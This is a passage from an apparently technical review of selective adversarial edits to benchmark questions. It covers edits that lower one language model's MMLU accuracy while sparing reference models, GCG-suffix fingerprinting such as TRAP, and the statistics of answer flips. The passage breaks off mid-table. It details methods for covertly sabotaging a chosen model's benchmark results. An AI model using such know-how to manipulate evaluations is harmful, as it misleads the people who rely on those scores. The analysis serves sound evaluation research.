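When Dubrovsky and colleagues used the reference check, they used every model in the search, so they had none left to test the results on. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* added a test on unseen models for its three targets, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

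| Models | Accuracy drop | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.38 to 0.44 | 108 to 125 |
| References | at most 0.04 | at most 11 |
| Unseen models | at most 0.10 | at most 29 |

This is the best evidence so far that edits to benchmark questions can be specific to one language model. If the edits had made the questions harder for all models, the unseen models should have lost close to 0.4. No unseen model lost more than 0.10, about a quarter of the 0.38 lost by the least affected target.

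To find what share of the successful edits affect only the target, an experimenter has to count the edits that change the target's answer and none of the unseen models' answers, because the models' accuracy drops aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose the target loses 0.38 in accuracy and each of three unseen models loses 0.10. If all three unseen models fail on the same questions, the edits that hurt only the target account for 0.28, or 74% of its loss. If they fail on entirely different questions, those edits account for only 0.08, or 21%.

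One would expect the unseen models' larger drop if the check removed most but not all of the generic edits, as in the calculation with two references. The paper also reports that edits found without the check often harmed several models at once, which suggests that the check protected models outside the search.

A comparison with the 2025 experiments gives only mixed support for that. In the 2025 runs between families without a check, the worst-affected other model lost 38% to 50% as much as the target with BAE, and 13% to 33% as much with DeepWordBug. The 26% in the 2026 experiment is below all the BAE figures but within the DeepWordBug range, and the two years' experiments used mostly different models. A direct test would compare edits found with and without the check on the same targets and unseen models.

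A strict check should have prevented the references' drop of up to 0.04. The drop could come from leftover text from failed searches, a difference in scoring between the search and the final test, or references that barely passed the check. Rerunning the references on the frozen edits, with exactly the settings used in the search, could show which. If the drop disappeared, the final test must have scored the models differently. If it remained and came only from questions where the search had failed, leftover text would be the likely cause. Losses on questions where the search had succeeded would point to unstable answers or a faulty check.

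If leftover text was the cause, it probably also accounts for part of the unseen models' 0.10. Restoring the original wording of those questions would then make the successful edits look more selective.

Smaller experiments in the same paper found the same broad pattern in four other settings:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, which shows that the effect isn't limited to MMLU.
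- Models within the Gemma family, where the target and the protected models should have more in common than models from different developers.
- Gemini-2.5-Flash as the target. Google doesn't release this model's weights, so the method can work on a commercial model without white-box access.
- Selective improvement.

These results make it less likely that the main finding depends on one benchmark or three particular targets. They are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because small experiments give less precise estimates. On GPQA Diamond, for example, each question changes accuracy by 0.005, so a drop of 0.10 is only about 20 questions.

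The edits that worked also differed in kind from one target to another, which fits with each model having weaknesses of its own.

### How far protection extends to similar models

Wang and colleagues measured how much protecting one image classifier helps a similar one. They used a similar model in place of the protected model as the reference in the joint loss, as an attacker without the protected model's weights would have to. The search therefore left out the protected model but included one like it.

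The table shows how often the attack on ImageNet photographs fooled the model it was meant to spare. In the VGG16 column the target was ResNet50, and in the ResNet50 column the target was VGG16.

| Reference used in the search | VGG16 fooled | ResNet50 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.28% | 37.93% |
| The model itself | 0.58% | 0.22% |
| A stand-in with the same architecture | 26.34% | 22.48% |
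| One relative with a different architecture | 37.73% or 39.92% | 31.98% or 32.23% |
| Two such relatives | 32.86% | 28.51% |

The relatives of VGG16 were the shallower VGG11 and the deeper VGG19, and those of ResNet50 were ResNet18 and ResNet34.

The joint loss removed about 99% of the transfer with direct access to the protected model. It removed 41% to 48% with a model of the same architecture in its place, and only 15% to 25% with one related model. Adding a second related model raised this to 25% to 35%.

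Wang and colleagues tested the same-architecture stand-ins on all six pairings of ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. The attack fooled the protected model on 21% to 31% of ImageNet photographs, compared with under 1% when it had direct access to that model. However, the two experiments have different baselines for the pairings that involve DenseNet121. An ordinary attack on ResNet50 fooled DenseNet121 on 51.31% of photographs in the direct-access experiment and on 81.50% in this one. The table leaves out DenseNet121 because the two experiments may have used different copies of it.

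The same-architecture results may also be too favourable. Wang and colleagues made a stand-in by resetting a model's final layer and retraining the model for 100 passes through the data. If they started from the protected model itself, the stand-in began with nearly all of the protected model's weights, and a stand-in trained from scratch would probably have given less protection.

Protection carried over better on CIFAR-10's small images than on ImageNet. The attack fooled the protected model on 3% to 11% of CIFAR-10 images with a stand-in of the same architecture, on 20% to 42% with one related model as the stand-in, and on 13% or 20% with two. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet models are more complicated, so a stand-in differs more from the original.

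The gap between references and unseen models was much smaller in the 2026 language-model experiment, with values of at most 0.04 on the references and at most 0.10 on unseen models. The search method may explain some of this. A gradient attack on a photograph can adjust every pixel to suit the reference's exact weights, and much of that adjustment is useless on any other model. A word search chooses from perhaps a few hundred candidates per question and uses only the references' answers, so it can't fit its edits to those models as closely. If so, a word search that had many more candidates, or that used the references' gradients, might produce edits that looked better on the references but were no better on unseen models.

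### Recognising a stolen model

The owner of a model may want to know whether another company's product secretly runs on it. One approach is to find a set of inputs, called a fingerprint, to which only the owner's model or a copy of it responds in a certain way. A fingerprint has to pass a stricter test than edits to a benchmark, because the suspect could be an unrelated model that the owner has never seen and couldn't include in the search, and a false alarm could lead the owner to accuse an innocent company of theft.

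Lukas and colleagues looked for altered images that would fool a classifier and its copies into giving the same wrong label, while independently trained classifiers gave a different one. They called such images conferrable, and scored an image *x* with a wrong label *t* as

Confer(*x*, *t*) = *D*(*x*, *t*) · (1 − *I*(*x*, *t*)),

where *D* is the share of derived models that give *x* the label *t*, and *I* is the share of independent models that do. The derived models had learned from the original model's labels, and the independent ones from the true labels. A score of 1 means that every derived model gives the label *t* and no independent model does. If 85% of derived models and 42% of independent ones give it, the score is 0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49.

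To make a fingerprint, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 derived and 18 independent models on CIFAR-10. They used gradients to search for images with high scores across all 36 models, and kept those that scored at least 0.95. A single derived model that disagreed was enough to exclude an image, because it would lower the score to 17/18, or 0.94.

The images scored close to 1 on the models used in the search but averaged only 0.49 on new models, as calculated above. Even though the search used 18 independent models as references, new independent models gave the images the same wrong label on 42% of tries. Lukas and colleagues suggest that using more reference models would help.

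Some of that 42% arises because some labels are easier to confuse than others. A classifier that misreads a cat is more likely to choose "dog" than "truck", so two unrelated classifiers can easily make the same mistake. Shared training data also contributed, since classifiers trained on CINIC, which adds images from another source, matched the fingerprint much less often. With larger changes to the images, more derived models gave the chosen label, but so did more independent ones. At the highest limit on those changes, 98% of derived models and 75% of independent ones did, for a score of about 0.24.

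Lukas and colleagues tested the method with 100 images on ten new models. They report that every derived model matched the fingerprint more often than every independent one, which gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. An older method had an AUC of 0.63, and chance would give 0.5.

A fingerprint can work this well with unreliable images because it depends on the total number of matches. On 100 images, a derived model might match about 85 times and an independent one about 42 times, so a threshold of 63 would separate them easily. Someone who wants to lower one model's benchmark score can't rely on the total, because every edit that also affects a competitor reduces the selectivity gap. Edits that hurt the target on 85% of questions and a competitor on 42% would work very well as a fingerprint, but they would hurt the competitor too often for a selective attack.

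The fingerprint also failed on a copy that the thief built from scratch with adversarial training. The copy matched only 15% of the images, so the owner would not have recognised it.

### TRAP and later methods for language models

TRAP, Gubri and colleagues' method for language models, queries only the target during the search, so every other model is unseen. It starts with a request such as "Write a random string composed of 4 digits" and adds a suffix of seemingly meaningless tokens. It then adjusts the suffix with GCG, which uses gradients to guide token replacements, until the target answers with a number chosen in advance. Other models should give that number only by chance.

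Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of three targets and collected ten answers to each suffix. When the chosen number had four digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave it 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97.0% and Guanaco-7B 100%. The false-alarm rate was about 0.2% or less. The other models in the test included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and larger versions of the three targets. No suffix that worked on a 7B target made the 13B version of that model give the chosen number.

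The length of the number sets a trade-off, shown here for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Digits | Target gives the chosen number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

Gubri and colleagues took the false-alarm rate to be the larger of the rate they observed and the chance of guessing the number. The 0.001% rate for five digits is the 1-in-100,000 chance of a correct guess.

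Testing on other models also exposed a shortcut in the search. In one trial, Gubri and colleagues banned digits from the suffix but allowed number words. The search found a suffix for Llama-2-7B-chat that contained "forty sevenones" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B then consistently answered 4713. The suffix had spelled out the answer instead of exploiting a weakness of the target, but it would have looked like a success if tested only on the target. The false alarm rate for Llama-2-7B-chat was 3.82% with no bans and 1.35% with only digits banned. Also banning 445 words related to numbers reduced it to 0.13%.

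TRAP's false-alarm rate counts only the cases in which another model gives one particular number out of 10,000, so it could be low even if the suffixes often change other models' answers. If a suffix changed GPT-4's answer from 7294 to 3816, the test would not count it. The prompt also asks for a random number, so no answer is correct. On a four-option benchmark question, any change in another model's answer counts against the edit. The 0.2% for TRAP and the 0.10 for unseen models on MMLU are therefore not comparable.

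The suffixes' reliability also depends on how a company has set up the model. They kept working at least 81% of the time when Gubri and colleagues varied the randomness of the answers within the usual range, but some system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) made them much less reliable. Gubri and colleagues propose adding other models to the loss to reduce false alarms further. Those models would then become references, so the researchers would need new models to measure the false-alarm rate.

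Since 2025, researchers have tested identification on many more models, often trying to recognise modified copies as well as exact ones. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* presents LLMPrint, which looks for prompts that make the original model slightly prefer one randomly chosen token to another. The paper tests LLMPrint on five original models and 693 modified versions, 463 with further training and 230 with weights stored less precisely. It reports high detection rates, almost no false alarms, and better results than TRAP. The versions that LLMPrint failed to recognise tended to have lost much of their ability on general benchmarks, including MMLU.

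There is no particular reason for an unrelated model to favor either token, so it might match the original on about half of the prompts. As with the conferrable images, identification has to rely on the total number of matches. LLMPrint sets the required number by testing models that don't derive from the original. Although those models weren't used to search for prompts, they were used to set the threshold, so a fair estimate of false alarms needs other models that were used for neither.

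The May 2026 survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* describes the field as in its early stages. Researchers use the terms "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently, and the survey proposes a common template for evaluating methods. Under this template, researchers would measure both false matches with unrelated models and missed copies, and would test fingerprints after ordinary changes such as further training and after deliberate attempts to remove them.

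Researchers could test selective edits to benchmarks in a similar way, by running the same edits, unchanged, on later versions of the target model. Developers often update their models, and an edit that depends on a fine detail of one version may stop working on the next. The test would show whether the edits exploit a lasting weakness or a peculiarity of one release.

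## Changed meanings and chance flips

A test on unseen models can show that an edit affects the target more than it affects others, but not that the correct answer stayed the same or that the target's original answer was stable. If the edit changed the correct answer, the target may have been right to switch. If the target was nearly undecided between two options, almost any rewording might have changed its answer.

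### What similarity and grammar filters miss

A similarity filter feeds the original and edited texts to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and rejects the edit if the cosine is below a threshold. Some attacks apply a similar test to each original word and its replacement. Grammar filters are often simpler, and the one in BAE checks only the part of speech.

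*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a changed meaning that can get past such filters. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Every new word is the right part of speech and most of the sentence is unchanged, but it no longer praises the film.

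TextFooler's own paper, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), reported that human raters gave its edits average similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 on two datasets. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, and got an average of 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". They argue that people tend to call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. When they tightened the filters to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that many published attacks changed the meaning, and proposed a better encoder for the filter.

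BAE did especially badly with human readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. Participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of unedited reviews but only 55.4% of those edited by BAE, little better than guessing. The figure may not carry over to MMLU, because reversing a review's sentiment is an easy way to flip a sentiment classifier, and exam questions have no sentiment to reverse. But it shows that passing BAE's filters is weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning.

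For a benchmark question, the correct answer matters more than the exact meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every kind of edit they used, and three experts also judged samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and split words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

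That is reassuring about unselected edits, but a search keeps only edits that flip the target model's answer. Suppose 0.2% of candidate edits change the correct answer and flip the target's answer 90% of the time, while the rest flip it 2% of the time. Then about 8% of the edits the search keeps have changed the correct answer, roughly forty times the share among all candidates. The share is probably higher with BAE, because its replacements needn't be synonyms.

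Language models also make mistakes as judges. *perturber* reports verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B on a small set of example edits. The model rated only 15% of the edits designed to change the content as having the same meaning, so it can detect many changes. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which can't have the same answer.

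### The edits that flipped Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B

In *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, manual inspection suggested that Qwen3.5-9B was more often vulnerable to coarse substitutions that corrupted a question's key terms. Gemma-3-12B was vulnerable to milder edits, including near-synonyms, shifts of register (how formal the wording is) and changes of capitalisation. These invented edits to an MMLU question illustrate the difference:

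| Kind of edit | Question |
|---|---|
| None | Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by |
| Corrupted key term | Large trumpet repeat expansions can be detected by |
| Near-synonym | Large triplet repeat expansions can be identified by |
| Register | Big triplet repeat expansions can be picked up by |
| Capitalisation | LARGE triplet repeat expansions can be detected by |

A triplet repeat expansion is a stretch of DNA in which a three-letter sequence repeats too many times. A geneticist might guess what "trumpet repeat expansions" meant, or might reasonably say that the question no longer made sense. The other three edited questions clearly still make sense. Equal drops in accuracy can therefore have different causes. Gemma-3-12B's flips are hard to attribute to unclear questions, whereas some of Qwen3.5-9B's may be reasonable responses to questions that the edits damaged.

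There is a similar doubt about the 2025 experiments. Dubrovsky and colleagues call their edits "semantically valid" in their conclusion, but elsewhere they say Qwen models were more sensitive to "meaning-modifying word substitutions". They also found that many edits put out-of-place words, such as "altitude", into technical questions.

Telling a language model to keep technical terms doesn't always work either. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* gave that instruction to Llama-3.3-70B, which it used to replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The new phrase describes the idea fairly well, but "hierarchy of needs" is the theory's name, and knowing that name is part of what the question tests.

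### Whether the references' answers prove that a question is valid

The reference check gives some evidence that an edit hasn't ruined a question. If it had, the reference models should have got the question wrong too, but they still get it right. For example, the check rejected "most" in the planet question because X and Y switched from Mercury to Mars.

But the argument depends on X and Y having worked out their answers from the edited question. If both had instead memorised the original item, they might answer Mercury to anything that resembled it, including the version with "most". W would correctly answer Mars to the edited question, and the search would accept the edit and count W's answer as a failure.

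This could happen with MMLU, which may overlap with the models' training data. Models also misapply methods they have learned. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) changed mathematics problems so that the original method no longer worked, and found that models sometimes used it anyway without checking whether it still applied.

A reference model may also infer the answer from the options, for example by ruling out any that are implausible or don't fit the remaining words. References that only guess would also pass the check sometimes. Two references guessing independently among four options are both right one time in 16. If the search finds six ruined versions of a question that flip the target's answer, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or 32%.

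Correct answers from unseen models don't establish that an edited question still has the same correct answer. Those models may have memorised the same public questions and can use the same answer options, so their correct answers show only that the edit didn't affect their answers. The argument from reference models is most convincing when the edit is mild, and in that case a human reader could confirm directly that the question's meaning hasn't changed.

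### Checks on the edited questions

The most direct way to check whether an edit changed a question's meaning is to have people answer the edited version. The raters would need to know the subject, such as law or medicine. Each rater should see only one version of a question, because someone who has just read the original may fill in what the edit removed. Raters should also answer some unedited questions, to show how often they disagree with the answer key even without an edit.

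In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a check like this with medical cases. They changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description and asked ten physicians and five language models whether the patient needed care. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Because a rewrite might have changed the medical facts, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same.

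The models' accuracy still fell on those cases, by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the cases were chosen because the physicians' answers hadn't changed, so we can learn little from that number, just as we can learn little from a reference model's zero. Gourabathina and colleagues also note that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. A rewrite could make a patient sound sicker without changing whether they need a test.

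Running each reference model on the four options without the question would help show how much the references depend on the question. If a reference still picks the correct option, its correct answer to the edited question is poor evidence that the edit did no damage. A variant would delete only the edited word. A reference that gives the same answer without the word wasn't relying on it, so its answer couldn't have revealed a bad replacement.

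To test for memorisation, the experimenter could write new questions after the models' training ended and run the same search on them. If selective edits were just as easy to find, memorised answers couldn't be the main explanation. The 2026 paper's experiment on GPQA Diamond doesn't settle this, because that benchmark is public too.

A test that takes less work would measure how well the reference check catches changed meanings. The experimenter deliberately reverses the meaning of 50 questions, as "most" did to the planet question, and counts the questions on which the references change their answers. If they change on 45, the check works well, but if they change on only 20, it probably missed many edits that changed the meaning.

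### How often answers flip anyway

Models also change their answers under harmless edits that nobody chose for their effect. In *perturber*, the "confusable words" edit, which for example turns "of" into "off", changed about fifty of each model's answers to 1,172 science questions, or about 4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 percentage points, about ten questions. If every change was between a right and a wrong answer, each model lost about 30 correct answers and gained about 20. One model correctly answered "Wind" when asked which of four options is not a form of precipitation, then switched to "Snow" when the question began "Which off the following".

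Other edits cause many more flips. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) reports flip rates of 28.8% to 45.1% for three open models on mathematics problems with changed names or rephrased numbers. Flip rates on MMLU are probably lower, because a multi-step calculation gives a model more chances to go wrong than a multiple-choice question does.

The padding experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of this background instability. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with ten different blocks of made-up words as padding. These are some of the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points after a correction for sampling noise:

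| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Average size of change per question | Drop on worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Random variation between runs doesn't explain most of this. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The padding therefore had a fairly repeatable effect on a given model's answer to a given question, even though its effects on different models were uncorrelated.

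A change like that can look just like a selective perturbation. It repeatedly flips one model's answer and leaves most other models' answers unchanged, but nobody searched for it, and the padding is unrelated to the question.

The models targeted in the 2026 study are also unstable in this way. A shorter block of padding lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU by 4.5 points. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, ordinary synonym replacement lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 8.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 8.1, although that experiment also rewrote the answer options. The selective edits lowered these models' accuracy by about 40 points, but some of that loss would have occurred with any rewording.

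### Why a search finds near-ties

If a model gives one option a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, a tiny disturbance can change its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that padding tended to have larger effects on questions where the model had been less certain. The rank correlation was 0.21, and the highest they could expect, given the noise in the measurements, was about 0.43. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the padding would help or hurt.

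Trying many edits makes this matter much more. Suppose a model is choosing between two options, and each harmless edit shifts the log-odds between them (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, the chances of a flip are:

| Probabilities of the two options | One edit flips the answer | At least one of 50 does |
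|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.38 | 16% | over 99% |
| 0.73 and 0.27 | 2% | 68% |
| 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.1% | 7% |

A single random edit would rarely flip an answer to which the model assigned a probability of 0.73, but a search over 50 candidate edits usually would. BAE can succeed even more often because it keeps its best partial edit and builds on it.

If other models have near-ties on different questions from the target, they will flip on only a few of the edits that flip the target, so most of those edits will pass the reference check. The edits will then reduce the target's accuracy a lot and unseen models' accuracy only a little, as in the 2026 experiment, even if the target has no systematic weakness. They would still be selective, but they might reveal only which questions produced near-ties in the target.

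Different kinds of edit affected Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which suggests that near-ties don't explain all the flips. An experimenter could check this by reporting the probability the target gave its original answer on each flipped question. If most of those probabilities were above 0.9, near-ties would explain very few of the flips.

### Rerunning the target and trying random edits

When a model's answers are sampled at random, a search can also produce false positives by chance. Suppose the target answers a question correctly 90% of the time, regardless of wording. If the search tries 50 rewordings and samples one answer to each, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The search will report a successful edit, but on reruns the target will still answer the edited question correctly 90% of the time.

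The solution is to select edits using one set of answers and measure their effect using another. Zhang and colleagues found a raw drop of 30.7 points on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-4.1 seemed to lose most from the padding. When they picked the worst tenth using half the answers and measured the drop with the other half, it was 23.5 points. When they simulated an experiment with no padding, by resampling the unpadded answers, the worst tenth still seemed to lose 11.0 points.

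Dubrovsky and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which removes most of this randomness. Rerunning the target with a trivial change to the prompt, such as an added blank line, would still be useful, because an edit that works only with one exact prompt probably depends on a near-tie between answers. *Brittlebench* also relied on a single run, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the edits from variation between runs.

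*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) uses a statistical test to determine whether an edit has changed a model's outputs. This works well for one edit chosen in advance. But if experimenters try 50 edits that have no effect, two or three will appear to have one by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they need a stricter threshold or a fresh test of the edit they select.

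Reruns can't show whether the target would have flipped under any edit of the same size, so the experimenter also needs a comparison with random edits. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) tested how polite and toxic wording affects seven models, and included random edits for comparison. The random edits lowered every model's accuracy by 7% to 36% of its original level, although the drop for one model was not statistically significant. For six of the seven models, random edits lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic wording did, so without the comparison a reader might have blamed the toxicity for the drop under toxic wording.

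The control for selective edits should be random edits that change the same number of words in the same part of the prompt and pass the same filters. One random edit per question would show how much accuracy the target loses from ordinary rewording. A second control should try as many random edits as the search tried, and keep any that flip the target's answer and pass the reference check. If this second control lowered the target's accuracy nearly as much as BAE did, the drop would come more from the number of tries than from BAE's choice of words.

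### An error bar for the accuracy drop

Suppose an experimenter rewords all 285 MMLU development questions, freezes the new wording, and runs a model on both versions. The model's answers change from right to wrong on 45 questions and from wrong to right on 17, so its accuracy drops by (45 − 17)/285, or 0.098.

To find the standard error, give each question a score of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. The drop is the average of these scores. If *a* is the share of questions lost, *b* the share gained and *n* the number of questions, the standard error is

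√[(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*].

Here *a* is 0.158 and *b* is 0.060, which gives a standard error of 0.027 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.045 to 0.151. The model probably did lose accuracy, but the true loss could be less than half the measured loss, or more than one and a half times it.

This method is called paired because it compares each question with its own edited version. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate sets of questions would ignore that most answers didn't change. If the model had started with 200 correct answers, that mistake would raise the standard error to about 0.040.

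*Same Meaning, Different Scores* applied McNemar's test to each model. The test uses only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong. If the rewording did no net harm, each of the 62 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 45 to 17 would happen less than once in a thousand experiments.

Neither calculation corrects for selection. If a search had picked the wording using the same answers, the count of 45 would be too high and the error bar would be centred on the wrong value. The experimenter would have to recount the flips using new answers.

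The selectivity gap is less certain than either of the drops it compares. Suppose an unseen model loses 20 questions and gains 17, a drop of 0.011 with a standard error of 0.021. The gap is then 0.088, and if the two models' changes are independent, its standard error is √(0.027² + 0.021²), or 0.034. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.16. The first model almost certainly lost more accuracy than the second, but 285 questions are too few to show whether the gap is above or below Dubrovsky and colleagues' threshold of 0.10.

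## Why an edit can affect one model and not another

A model's answer is easy to change when its top two answers are nearly tied, but this doesn't explain why the same edit leaves another model's answer unchanged. For linear classifiers, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, whether an edit changes both models' answers or only one depends mainly on the angle between their weight vectors.

### Two linear classifiers

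A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. It chooses between two labels according to whether the score is positive. Let *w* and *v* be the weight vectors of the target and the reference. Adding an edit *r* to the input changes the target's score by *w* · *r* and the reference's by *v* · *r*.

An ordinary attack points the edit *r* in the same direction as the weight vector *w* or in the opposite direction. If *r* has length *e*, the target's score moves by *e*‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, and no other edit of that length moves the score further.

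If the reference's score has to stay the same, then *v* · *r* = 0, so the edit must be perpendicular to *v*. With an angle θ between the two weight vectors, *w* is the sum of a piece along *v*, of length ‖*w*‖ cos θ, and a piece perpendicular to *v*, of length ‖*w*‖ sin θ. The piece along *v* adds nothing to *w* · *r*, so

|*w* · *r*| ≤ *e*‖*w*‖ sin θ.

The edit reaches this maximum when it points along the perpendicular piece. A selective edit has to be 1/sin θ times as long as an ordinary edit to move the target's score by the same amount.

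| Cosine of the angle | Sine | Length of a selective edit, relative to an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

These lengths are upper limits for a reference that starts with the right answer, because it only has to keep its answer, not its exact score. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and the target is one unit from its decision boundary, where its score is zero. An ordinary edit just over one unit long flips the target and moves the reference about 0.9 units towards its own boundary. If the reference started a full unit away, it keeps its answer, so the edit is selective without having to be longer. If it started half a unit away, the shortest selective edit is 1.36 units long. The full 2.3 units are needed only if the reference started on its boundary. Selective edits are therefore easiest to find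 on questions where the target has low confidence and the references have high confidence.

### Adding references

With several references, the edit has to be perpendicular to all their weight vectors. It can use only the part of *w* that no weighted sum of those vectors can reproduce. If every pair of models, including the target, has the same cosine *c*, then with *k* references that part has length

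‖*w*‖ √(1 − *kc*²/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

With a cosine of 0.9, a selective edit has to be 2.3 times as long as an ordinary one for one reference, 2.6 times for two, 2.9 times for five and 3.0 times for ten. It never has to be more than 3.2 times as long, however many references there are. Extra references add little to the length because all the models share the same thing, so an edit that avoids it for one reference mostly avoids it for the others.

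References that each share something different with the target are much more restrictive. If six references have weight vectors that are perpendicular to one another and each have a cosine of 0.4 with the target's, any one of them alone would lengthen the edit by only 9%, but all six together would make it five times as long.

### Where the linear picture fails

In a non-linear model, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it changes from one input to the next. The angle between two models' gradients at the original image predicts the effect of very small edits, but may be a poor predictor for larger ones.

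An attacker editing text can't move the input in any direction. They have a list of perhaps 200 candidate edits, and there may be none close to perpendicular to the reference's gradient. For text, the correlation between the two models' score changes across many edits is a more useful measure than the angle between their gradients. For two linear models and edits in random directions, this correlation equals the cosine of that angle.

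Suppose the changes follow a normal distribution, and each model flips when its score falls by two standard deviations. If the 200 candidates are independent, the results are:

| Correlation between score changes | Target flips that leave the reference's answer unchanged | Chance that at least one of 200 edits is selective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 46% |

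A search over words can often find an edit that changes only one model's answer by trying enough candidates, even when the models respond very similarly. The chances are probably lower than they would be if the candidates were independent, because many of them replace the same word.

### Why edits usually transfer

Two classifiers that do the same task well usually rely on some of the same evidence. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues showed this with handwritten 3s and 7s in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They shifted each image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

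The models' decision boundaries also tend to be close together. In one experiment, the nearest boundary in the direction of the attack was 1.64 units away on average, and the boundaries of two ordinarily trained networks were 0.32 units apart. The attack used edits five units long, which usually carried an image past both boundaries. An edit of about 1.7 or 1.8 units would more often have stopped between them and fooled only one network. A word search stops at the first edit that flips the target's answer, so it may often stop just past the target's boundary. This could partly explain why BAE hurt its target most even without a reference check.

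An attacker can also choose from many directions in which to edit an image. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perpendicular edits that each fooled a network on the same image. They found an average of 44 for fully connected networks, 25 of which also fooled a second network, and 15 for convolutional networks, only two of which did. But when they used a single edit per image, it transferred 94% of the time between the fully connected networks and 69% of the time between the convolutional ones. The most damaging direction is thus much more likely to transfer than the others, many of which a selective attack could use.

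*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three influences on transfer: how closely the two models' gradients align, how vulnerable the receiving model is, and how much the attacked model's loss varies. A steadier loss leads the attack to edits that work on more models. A selective attack should therefore be easiest when the references are hard to fool and their gradients point in different directions from the target's.

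### Two cases where edits don't transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which transfer fails. They first trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can multiply pairs of pixel values, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of edits transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s, and retrained both models.

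The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly, since it is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. The quadratic model can use this product, but the linear model only adds up pixel values, so it still relies on the digit's shape. Altering the shape therefore fools only the linear model, reversing one pixel's sign fools only the quadratic model, and fooling both requires both edits. The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave their product unchanged, so the attack presumably flips only one.

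Two accurate models can therefore be vulnerable to different edits. But the experimenters added the extra clue themselves, and they leave open whether real datasets contain similar clues.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found edits that don't transfer without planting a clue. The target was a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the references were ten more, identical except for their random starting weights. The attack pushed the target towards a chosen wrong label and the references towards the right one. Nakkiran then tested the edits on a newly trained ResNet18:

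| Limit on the edit | Attack | Target gives the chosen label | Unseen model gives it too |
|---|---|---|---|
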